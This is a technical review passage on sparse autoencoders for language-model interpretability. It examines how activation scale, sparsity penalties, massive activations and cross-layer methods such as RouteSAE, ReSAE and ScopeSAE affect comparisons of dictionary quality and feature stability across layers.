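Take an SAE with an L1 penalty, and let α be the coefficient that sets the weight of the penalty. On an activation x, the SAE has feature activations f and a reconstruction x̂. Now multiply every activation by s, and multiply the SAE's learned offsets by s as well. The feature activations and the reconstruction also become s times as large, because ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged. The loss becomes

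‖sx − sx̂‖² + α‖sf‖₁ = s²‖x − x̂‖² + αs‖f‖₁ = s² × (‖x − x̂‖² + (α/s)‖f‖₁)

Multiplying the whole loss by s² doesn't change which SAE minimizes it, so training on the longer activations with coefficient α has the same best solution as training on the original ones with α/s. With s = 8.3, the squared error grows 69-fold but the penalty only 8.3-fold, so α has the same effect as 0.12α would on the original activations.

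For a single feature whose correct activation is a, the SAE chooses the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + αf. This gives f = a − α/2, or zero if a is less than α/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the case a = 1 and α = 1, in which the SAE reconstructs only half of the activation. If the scale is 8.3 times larger and α is unchanged, the SAE reconstructs 7.8 out of 8.3 and loses only 6% of the activation. A weaker feature with a = 0.4 stays off at the original scale, but at the larger scale its correct activation is 3.3 and it fires at 2.8.

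With a fixed α, a layer with longer activations should get a dictionary with more active features, less shrinkage and better reconstruction. Without a correction, the JumpReLU SAEs in *Gemma Scope* would be even more sensitive to activation scale. Their penalty depends on the number of active features, which doesn't change with s, so the coefficient would act like α/s². At s = 8.3, that is about one sixty-ninth of α.

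An SAE trained on raw activations therefore responds strongly to their length, but normalisation makes that length matter little to the next block, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also notes.

### How much this explains in Pythia-70M

The 2023 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues is open to this criticism because it used α = 0.00086 at every layer of Pythia-70M, with dictionaries twice as wide as the residual stream. Scale could affect only the SAEs in this comparison. PCA and ICA find the same directions if all activations are multiplied by a constant, and the coordinate axes and random directions don't depend on the activations. The scoring procedure also rescales every feature's activations to a range from 0 to 10. If the activation norm grew with depth, the later SAEs would be less sparse while the baselines stayed the same.

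A less sparse dictionary could well have lower scores. Gao and colleagues found that explanations based on patterns of tokens got worse as L0 increased. But Heap and colleagues saw little difference in scores between SAEs with 4 and 32 active features, so the effect may be small.

It also depends on how much the norm grows within six layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that the mean norm increased across layers in the models they studied, most of them from the Pythia family. If the norm grew at GPT2-XL's rate, it would increase by a factor of only 1.25 over the five steps from Pythia-70M's first layer to its last. α would then act like 0.00069 in the last layer, which is probably too small a change to matter much. If the norm grew as much as in GPT-2 small, α would act like 0.0002, which could raise L0 considerably. If the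 norm fell in the last layer, the penalty would be too strong there instead of too weak.

Activation growth, however large, can't fully explain the low scores in this model's later layers. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, with 32 active features at every layer, and scores in Pythia-70M still fell with depth. But their result concerns only the score itself, so scale could still have contributed to the shrinking lead over ICA. The L0 and explained variance of the six original dictionaries would help settle this, because both should rise with depth if α was effectively too weak in the later layers.

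Differences in sparsity don't explain the decline in GPT-2 small either. The attention dictionaries at layers 2, 4 and 8 had similar L0 values, yet Kissane and colleagues judged far fewer features interpretable at layer 8 than at the other two.

### What the usual corrections leave out

The simplest correction is to divide all activations at a layer by one number, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al.) does this because raw norms varied over several orders of magnitude between layers and between the parts of a layer. After training, it rescales the SAE's weights so that the SAE works on unscaled activations. With this correction, the same sparsity coefficient has a similar effect at different layers.

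Dividing each layer's activations by a single number does not change the proportions within an activation. Suppose the newest layer's contribution is at a right angle to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long. It makes up about 1% of the squared length both before and after the division, so an SAE could ignore it and still explain about 99% of the squared length. If late layers add little relative to what is already there, as in Llama 3.1 70B, the dictionaries of SAEs trained there may mostly contain features that earlier layers added.

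The division also doesn't change how much each dimension counts towards the error, but the next block multiplies the dimensions by its own learned constants. Across 16 language models, *LayerRoPE* found that these constants change systematically with depth. Two SAEs with equal errors on normalised activations can therefore distort the next block's input by different amounts.

Another option is to divide only the reconstruction error by the variance of the activations. *FineScope* (2025) uses a loss of this kind to make errors comparable across layers and the other loss weights easier to transfer. For an SAE with an L1 penalty on raw activations, however, this would reverse the bias. The error term would no longer depend on s, but the penalty would still grow with s, so the effective penalty coefficient would be αs, which would penalize the later layers more.

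TopK avoids this problem because its main loss has no sparsity penalty. Multiplying the activations by s multiplies that loss by s², and the best solution stays the same apart from scale. Training can still differ, because the learned offsets have to move s times as far at the same learning rate.

Fixing k also means deciding how many features an activation should have, which an L1 penalty partly avoids. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) argues that the right number is unknown and that the choice of k has no theoretical basis. The paper proposes an encoder that picks the number for each input by matching the norm of the feature activations to a target calculated from the norm of the input. In tests on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2, the paper reports an advantage over TopK designs at layers 6 and 8.

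Researchers can also tune the coefficient separately for each layer, but they need a target. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, reconstruction got steadily worse as sparsity increased, and the curve had no bend that would suggest a natural setting. Lieberum and colleagues release several SAEs for each layer, at different levels of sparsity, instead of choosing a single value. Researchers can therefore compare layers at equal L0, although many later studies have used only one SAE per layer.

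### A few very large activations

A few tokens with very large activations can make the average norm misleading. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the norm of the first token in GPT-2 models rises very sharply at particular attention layers. Such tokens often serve as attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of the attention from other tokens.

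The usual correction for activation scale can create the kind of difference between layers that it was meant to remove. If one token in 1,000 has a norm of 3,000 and all the others have a norm of 10, the mean squared norm is about 9,100, and the correction divides every activation by about 95, the square root of that mean. Ordinary tokens then have a norm of about 0.1 instead of 1, and an L1 penalty is almost ten times as strong for them, relative to reconstruction error, as at a layer without the outlier.

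The same tokens distort explained variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share U splits into two parts:

U(total) = w × U(main direction) + (1 − w) × U(everything else)

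The SAEs reproduced the main direction almost perfectly, so the first part was close to zero and

U(everything else) ≈ U(total) / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

The share w can differ greatly between layers of the same model. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last. If w is 93% at layer 12, an SAE that explains 99% of the total variance there would leave about 14% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. At layer 23, an SAE that also explains 99% would leave at most 1.1% of it unexplained. The two SAEs would have the same explained variance, although the first misses a share more than ten times as large outside the main direction. If SAEs were of equal quality at every layer, explained variance would still fall towards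 the last layer because w falls.

Very large activations also take up features. On tokens with these activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions that partly overlap with the main direction of the activation. The features are also less reliable, because each training run combines different features to reproduce the same direction.

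Several remedies exist, and none works everywhere:

- **Leaving out special tokens.** Lieberum and colleagues excluded the markers for the beginning and end of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position reduces the main direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% afterwards, because other positions have very large activations as well.
- **Filtering by norm.** The makers of *Qwen Scope*, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, removed activations with extreme norms before training. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on these SAEs, and each removed about 0.8% of activations. Without the filter, the unexplained share outside the main direction was 92 to 220 times the total unexplained share. With it, the two were almost equal.
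- **Rescaling every token separately.** Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries and scale the result to length 1, so no token can dominate by its norm. A few large dimensions can still dominate within a token. If one of 768 dimensions is 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, everything but that dimension makes up less than 0.1% of the squared length, before and after rescaling.
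- **Whitening.** This transformation stretches and shrinks the activations until they vary about equally in every direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the error outside the main direction by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value.
- **Bypassing the main direction.** Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error outside it by between 0.8 and 33.9%, depending on the model, and reduced the loss increase by up to 44%. It requires retraining the SAE and removes only one direction.

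### Differences that remain after normalisation

The main objection to this view is that SAE quality still varies across layers after correcting for activation scale. The loss increase grows with depth in *Llama Scope*, and feature descriptions do worse at middle depth in Gemma 2, even though activations were normalised at every layer for both sets of SAEs. In the clinical model, explained variance fell through most of the network even though the number of active features was the same at every layer.

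Very large activations don't explain these differences in Llama and Gemma 2 either. Delisle and Tan compared the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction with the share left unexplained in total. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for *Gemma Scope*, *Llama Scope* and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, so their reported figures are close to the corrected ones. It was 1.49 for a set of Pythia SAEs and 2.1 for *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers Gemma 3. At that last ratio, an SAE that leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 21% unexplained outside the main direction. The correction therefore matters more for comparing layers of Gemma 3 than for comparing layers of Gemma 2.

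Scale can't be the whole cause. It better explains particular results, such as comparisons of explained variance on raw activations or of SAEs trained with one fixed L1 coefficient. Differences in sparsity are harder to rule out as a cause, because normalising the activations doesn't give every layer the same L0. Repeating the tests that found the dip in the middle layers of Gemma 2 at several levels of sparsity would show how much of the dip depends on L0.

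### A protocol for comparing layers

A fair comparison would control for scale, sparsity and chance at the same time:

1. Use the same text and the same token positions at every layer. Leave out special tokens and activations with extreme norms, and report how many tokens this removes.
2. Subtract the average activation at each layer and measure how much of the remaining variance lies along the first principal component. If the share is large at any layer, bypass that direction at all of them.
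3. Divide the activations at each layer by a constant so that their mean squared norm is 1. Do this after the first two steps, so that outliers don't determine the constant.
4. Train SAEs with the same design, dictionary size and amount of data, at five or more levels of sparsity and with at least three random seeds.
5. Compare the layers at equal L0 and again at equal explained variance outside the main direction. Report the share of dead features alongside.
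6. Score a random sample of a few hundred live features per layer with the same test, and score a baseline such as ICA at each layer too.

The fifth step compares layers at both equal L0 and equal explained variance because either comparison alone can be biased. Equal L0 puts a layer at a disadvantage if its activations contain more parts, while equal explained variance allows that layer more active features, which may lower its scores. A difference between layers that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come from the choice of sparsity.

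The protocol would take little compute on Pythia-70M. Six layers, five sparsity levels and three seeds make 90 SAEs, and a training run in the 2023 study took less than an hour on a single GPU.

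## The view that a single layer is the wrong unit

The comparisons so far treat each layer separately, with its own SAE and its own features. That would be a mistake if a language model builds its features over several layers and then keeps them for several more. An SAE trained on one layer would learn some features that are only partly formed and relearn others already present in the previous layer.

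Yun and colleagues followed a direction for converted measurements through BERT and found it much less reliable at layer 8 than at layer 10, which suggests how a half-formed feature would look. An SAE trained only at layer 8 might learn a feature that fits its description about two thirds of the time and would therefore score badly.

Relearning is a less obvious problem, because content carried over from earlier layers is part of the activation and the SAE has to reproduce it. But describing this content uses up some of the limited number of features that can be active on each token. If an SAE can use 32 features on a token and 24 of them describe this content, only eight are left for what the layer has added.

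### Features passed on, combined and specialised

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the 24,576-feature SAEs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. One chain of features for panic runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

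GPT-3.5's descriptions of the features in this chain varied noticeably, from instances of the word "panic" to a sense of urgency or crisis. Chains like this could help distinguish between explanations for the differences between layers. If a feature's score changed as it was passed from layer to layer, an increase in the feature's complexity would be an unlikely cause.

Other features combine earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia is active almost only when two layer 1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for places such as Estonia, are both active, much like a logical AND. A layer 2 feature for the word "currently" behaves like an OR of two layer 1 features. Some features also specialise. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responds to evidence in court. These links are correlations, and they only weakly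 matched how later features changed when Balcells and colleagues removed earlier ones.

The trend with depth fits this view poorly. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do so in the later layers. Late dictionaries therefore seem to relearn the least, so relearning can't easily explain why late features would be worse.

Some of this turnover may come from the SAEs rather than the language model, since two SAEs trained on the same layer don't learn exactly the same features. Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that disappear are still present in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE fails to reproduce, and found no sign that they are. But this check would miss a feature that the model had moved to a new direction, or one that the next SAE reproduced with a combination of other features.

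### Matching by permutation

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features without running any text. They treat the dictionary at one layer as a reordered copy of the dictionary at the next and look for the reordering that makes the paired weights as similar as possible:

total distance = Σ ‖dᵢ − d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ is that of its partner in the next layer. The full method adds the same distance for the encoder weights and the offsets. Before matching, it multiplies each feature's decoder direction by the feature's activation threshold and divides the encoder direction by the same threshold. This accounts for the growth in activations from layer to layer without changing the SAE's output, and it improved the matches.

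A language model then compared the written descriptions of matched features in Gemma-2-2B. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. From there, similarity declined gradually but was still considerable about five layers later.

This is the opposite of the trend in GPT-2 small, but the result for Gemma's early layers may be weak evidence about the model itself. Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute it to uneven sparsity. L0 varies between 59 and 141 in the first five layers, then stays between 68 and 83 until the last layer. Choosing SAEs with similar L0 values made the matched features better at reconstructing the next layer. Poor descriptions could also hide good matches, since matched features in the early layers tended to be active together more often than the judge's verdicts would suggest. The method also pairs every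 feature, even one that has no counterpart.

The evidence that features persist is clearer in the later layers. From layer 10 on, Balagansky and colleagues could skip a layer and estimate its output from the matched features with little increase in loss. However, Lad and colleagues found that deleting a middle layer from other models reduces their performance only a little, so the skipping result is weaker evidence than the similar feature descriptions.

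If features in the second half of Gemma-2-2B keep their meaning for about five layers, most of them are probably not half-formed at any one of those layers, which also counts against part of the view.

### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the residual stream activations from all layers, treating the activation at each layer as a separate training example. For a given token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, but that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active at every later layer.

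They measured a feature's spread across layers as the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the feature is at each layer. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half. The variance is 0 for any single token but 1 over all tokens. In the Pythia models, the average variance of a feature over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the total variance across features. The variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens.

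This result may differ from the chains in GPT-2 small because the two methods match features differently. Balcells and colleagues compared when features are active, whereas a feature can match the same entry in a shared dictionary at two layers only if its direction stays nearly the same. A feature could therefore persist but stop matching its entry as its direction changes. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first using a learned transformation, called the tuned lens, to translate each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer. Features then stayed active over only modestly more layers on the same token. The limit of 32 active features may also explain part of the difference, because a feature that is still present drops out when 32 others are stronger.

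Lawson and colleagues compared a dictionary shared between layers with single-layer SAEs and found that sharing didn't reduce reconstruction quality much. The average loss increase was 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models, but it reached 1.48 in Gemma-2-2B.

### Crosscoders

The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes a token's activations at several layers with one set of features. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder:

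f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

A feature that persists from layer 3 to layer 8 can then take up one entry instead of six, even if its direction changes from layer to layer.

The design has drawbacks. A crosscoder for nine layers has about nine times as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width. Lawson and colleagues tried a related design that joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, but abandoned it because it no longer showed at which layer a feature was active. They also doubted that the layers should be combined, because early and late activations can contain such different information.

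### RouteSAE

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, let a small router choose one layer for each token. Their RouteSAE covers layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, and works in four steps:

1. Add up the token's activations at the nine layers.
2. Multiply the sum by a learned matrix to get one number per layer, and turn these numbers into weights that add up to 1.
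3. Take the activation from the layer with the largest weight and multiply it by that weight.
4. Reconstruct the result with a TopK SAE that all the layers share.

Shi and colleagues train the router and the SAE together to minimise reconstruction error. At an L0 of 64, they report 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs and a 22.3% higher interpretation score. GPT-4o produced the scores by rating 100 features per method from 1 to 5.

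Shi and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts. By this rule, RouteSAE has more than 4,000 interpretable features, a TopK SAE at layer 11 has more than 3,000, and a crosscoder has only about 200. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the crosscoder, which probably needs a lower threshold. A crosscoder feature writes to nine layers at once, so its activations can easily be on a different scale. The team also had to build the crosscoder from a written description, without official code or settings. GPT-4o's ratings, which don't depend on how many features pass the threshold, were similar for the crosscoder (about 3.9) and the TopK SAE.

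Learned routing may not be the main source of RouteSAE's gain in interpretable features. When Shi and colleagues replaced the router with random choices, the SAE sometimes found a larger number of interpretable features than RouteSAE, though the number fell faster as L0 rose. Its interpretation scores were higher than the TopK SAE's but lower than RouteSAE's. Mixing layers alone therefore seems to account for part of the improvement.

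Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) later retrained RouteSAE on the same model and layers for *ScopeSAE*, but did not reproduce the gain in features. They counted 2,784 interpretable features, against 2,916 for a TopK SAE at layer 11. The interpretation scores were 4.25 for RouteSAE and 4.15 for the TopK SAE. The retrained router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, so the result was nearly an ordinary SAE on that layer. They argue that training on reconstruction error rewards the router for choosing whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct.

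Shi and colleagues had reported a U-shaped distribution of weights, with the shallowest and deepest of the nine layers weighted most. Both reports can be right, because the SAE uses only the layer with the largest weight. If layer 3 had a weight of 0.20 and layer 11 a weight of 0.19 on every token, their average weights would be nearly equal, but the router would always choose layer 3.

### Training only on what is new

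Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate SAE for each layer but first remove what an earlier layer predicts. From the activations h₁ and h₂ at two selected layers, they fit a linear map with an offset and train the later SAE on the remainder:

r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

If h₂ is (10, 1) and the map predicts (10, 0), the remainder is (0, 1). An ordinary SAE could ignore the new part with little added reconstruction error, but this method leaves only the new part to learn. It also rescales the remainder at each layer to a common size, whereas ordinary normalisation rescales only the whole activation.

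The method reconstructs the later layer by applying the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and adding the reconstructed remainder. A feature that the model simply passes on should mostly vanish from the later dictionary, while one that works like a logical AND should partly remain, because a linear map can't fully predict it.

Poduval and colleagues tested ReSAE on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and on several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia, ReSAE explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (0.78 to 0.86, against 0.82 to 0.90), but its dictionaries contained fewer near-duplicate directions. When they replaced all the selected layers of Gemma-2-9B in one run, ReSAE increased the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half the increase with ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37). In Pythia, ReSAE did better in this test only with 160 or more active features per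 layer.

The comparison isn't quite even, because every reconstruction after the first also uses the features of the earlier SAEs. With 160 active features per SAE, the reconstruction at Pythia's layer 18 can depend on up to 640 features, while an ordinary SAE at that layer has to reconstruct the whole activation from 160.

Other tests gave mixed results. With 40 active features per layer in Pythia, simple classifiers that used only five features were right 87.9% of the time with ReSAE and 84.9% with ordinary SAEs. But ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading association from a classifier without damaging the rest.

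### Choosing the layer by its influence on the prediction

ScopeSAE also picks one layer per token, but by the layer's estimated influence on the model's prediction. For each layer, Zeng and colleagues calculate

s = g · h

where h is the activation and g is the gradient of the log probability of the next token, which describes how that probability responds to small changes in h. The score estimates how far the log probability would fall if h were set to zero. The layer with the highest score supplies the activation, and one TopK SAE learns from the activations chosen in this way.

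Zeng and colleagues rescale the scores across layers before choosing, to keep differences in gradient size from biasing the choice, but the rescaling can't change which score is highest. It subtracts the same number from all of a token's scores and divides them all by the same number. Any bias of gradient scores towards particular layers therefore remains.

On layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, ScopeSAE produced 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for the TopK SAE at layer 11. Its interpretation score was 4.44, compared with 4.15 for the TopK SAE. The count uses the same threshold of 15 as the RouteSAE study. Surprisingly, replacing the model's activations with ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, so the model predicted text better than with its own activations. The TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10.

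The choice of layer depends on the true next token, which isn't available when the model makes a prediction. Choosing among nine layers can leak enough information about that token to lower the loss by up to ln 9, or about 2.2, which is 11 times the reported gain. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the model's own most likely token in place of the true one. The loss fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 with the true token, so knowledge of the answer doesn't explain the gain in this model. The choice of layer alone doesn't explain it either, because the same rule applied to separately trained single-layer SAEs raised the loss by 0.081.

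The gain seems to come from making the model more confident in its top prediction. When selection used the true token, the loss fell by 0.438 where that prediction was correct and rose by 0.144 where it was wrong. According to Zeng and colleagues, this happens because the SAE's errors lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the prediction, while its reconstructions strengthen the part of the activation that supports the prediction. When they retrained the decoder to keep the model's original output probabilities, the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07.

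Greater confidence lowers the loss only if the model's confidence was too low before. The published figures imply a normal loss of about 3.98, or a perplexity above 50. Cunningham and colleagues measured a perplexity of 25 for the far smaller Pythia-70M, though on different text. All four models in the ScopeSAE study had been tuned to follow instructions, which may have made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the loss fell by as much as 1.15, which would cut perplexity by about two thirds. Repeating the test on models without instruction tuning would show whether the effect is general. Multiplying all the final logits by a constant slightly above 1 would be a simple baseline, since it also makes a model more confident.

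Better prediction is a doubtful advantage in a tool for explaining a model. ScopeSAE's reconstructions changed the model's output probabilities far more than the TopK SAE's did, and their reconstruction error was nearly twice as high (0.24 against 0.13).

### Removing the differences or averaging over them

To check that layer 11 was a fair baseline, Zeng and colleagues also trained an ordinary TopK SAE on every layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all with 64 active features and 16,384 features in total. Some of their results were:

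| Layer | Loss increase | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 2,815 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 3,074 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 3,135 |
| 9 | 0.108 | 2,837 |
| 11 | 0.114 | 2,916 |
| 13 | 0.176 | 2,861 |
| 15 | 0.389 | 2,675 |

The loss increase grows with depth, as it did in *Llama Scope*, and more than doubles between layers 13 and 15. The number of interpretable features hardly changes. RouteSAE and ScopeSAE use only layers 3 to 11, which excludes the layers where ordinary SAEs increase the loss most, so their better averages don't show that they would reduce the loss increase at those layers.

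ScopeSAE's features also remain tied to single layers. In a sample of 100, 87 drew all their strongest activations from one layer. One feature for "act" and "acting" came only from layer 3, and one for "free" only from layer 11. The dictionary is therefore more like a collection of small single-layer dictionaries than a set of features that span the model, so an average over all its features can hide differences between layers. Zeng and colleagues could look for such differences by grouping the features by layer and comparing their scores, but they would need many more than 100 features.

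ReSAE is better suited to removing the differences between layers, because it keeps one dictionary per layer and changes what each has to learn. But Poduval and colleagues report its results for sets of layers combined, and in Gemma-2-9B they stop at layer 26 of 42. Scoring ReSAE features and ordinary SAE features at every layer would test the view directly. If relearned content makes some layers look worse, the scores should vary less across layers once that content is removed.

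## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree less in later layers

Comparing separately trained dictionaries helps distinguish badly learned features from badly described ones, because the comparison doesn't rely on descriptions. If two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random initial weights (different seeds) learn the same feature, that feature is probably not an accident of one training run, even if it is hard to describe.

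### How to match two dictionaries

Researchers usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Researchers compare features from two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then pair the features of the two dictionaries and report the share of pairs with a similarity above a threshold, often 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

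Suppose one SAE has learned a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and another has learned b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and b₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarities are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.28 | 0 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The simplest method matches each feature to the most similar one in the other dictionary. Here a₁ goes with b₁, while a₂ and a₃ both go with b₃, and two of the three pairs pass the threshold. One-to-one pairing uses each feature only once and maximizes the total similarity, which pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂. The average similarity is 0.72, but only one of these three pairs passes the threshold.

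The choice of method seems to matter little in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

### What each view predicts

If SAEs fit later layers less well, separately trained SAEs should agree less in those layers, because an SAE's starting weights may determine which parts of an activation it leaves out or merges. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in artificial data. When the data had ten times as many true directions as the SAE had features, the average similarity between matched features of two runs was only 0.60. It was close to 0.97 in a smaller test with equal numbers of directions and features.

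If late features score poorly because the tests look only at inputs, the late dictionaries are sound, and agreement between separately trained dictionaries should not change with depth. If early features score well because they are simple, agreement should be high in early layers, but only if simple features are also active often, since frequent features are easier to learn reliably.

### Agreement across seeds, layer by layer

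In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, shared 42% of their features, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. Across nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. An SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of its features.

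Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between separately trained dictionaries was almost constant in the middle layers and lower in the earlier layers and the last one.

Gerasimov and colleagues give each feature a reappearance rate, the share of other training runs that contain a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if the rate is 95% or more and unstable if it is 5% or less. Their TopK SAEs on the residual stream gave these results for two dictionary sizes:

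| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
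| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

In GPT-2, agreement rises with depth, and the trend holds across the full set of layers, with 21 SAEs per layer. Between layers 4 and 10, the stable share of features grows by 5 percentage points in the wide dictionaries and 15 in the narrower ones. In Gemma-2-2B, unstable features are rare at all three layers. The stable share has no clear trend in the small dictionaries, and in the large ones it is somewhat lower at the two later layers.

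The results for Pythia-160M are less regular. At layer 7, the share of unstable features jumps from 9.6% in SAEs with 32,768 features to 46.8% in SAEs with 65,536. No other layer has a similar jump, so this one may reflect a problem with those particular SAEs.

The Gemma measurements stop at layer 18 of 26, so they miss the last layers, where a poor fit would be most likely. The drop in agreement that Paulo and Belrose saw in the last layer is compatible with a poor fit there. In the small clinical model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied, agreement does generally decline with depth.

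### Rare features and shared planes

SAEs learn features more reliably when those features are active more often. Song and colleagues matched features between TopK SAEs at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often both features were active. The average similarity was 0.51 for features active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, 0.84 for those active on 54 to 1,200, and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700. The two extreme groups have only 127 and 33 features, but the averages for the groups in between also rise steadily.

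Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, but many unshared features were active more often than the shared ones.

But simple features are not always frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe features at layer 7 of GPT-2. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones were active on 0.44%.

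This weakens the prediction of high agreement in early layers. If the dictionary at layer 4 contains many features for rare word fragments, its features could be simple and still match poorly. The descriptions cover only layer 7, so this explanation for the low agreement at layer 4 is still untested.

Stable features also had higher detection scores, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. But a feature can be easy to describe and still be missing from another run. One Pythia-160M feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.865, although its match in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

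Two SAEs can capture similar content even when their features agree poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features span nearly the same dimensions from run to run, even though the individual directions change. They reproduced this in artificial data with 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in directions throughout the space and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a direction learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, and which set an SAE learns depends on the random seed.

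Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing stable ones, although four times as many unstable features were removed to compensate for their lower activity.

### Other influences and the level of chance

Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained dictionaries overlap less when they are wider or have more active features (a higher L0), and more when they are trained longer. In GPT-2, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%. Balagansky and colleagues likewise had more trouble matching features between adjacent layers when more than 100 were active. Layers with different L0 values can therefore differ in agreement even if their dictionaries are equally good.

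The share of unstable features at layer 7 of GPT-2 fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. If features in later layers take more data to learn, a short training run could still make dictionaries agree less in those layers, and longer training would remove that difference.

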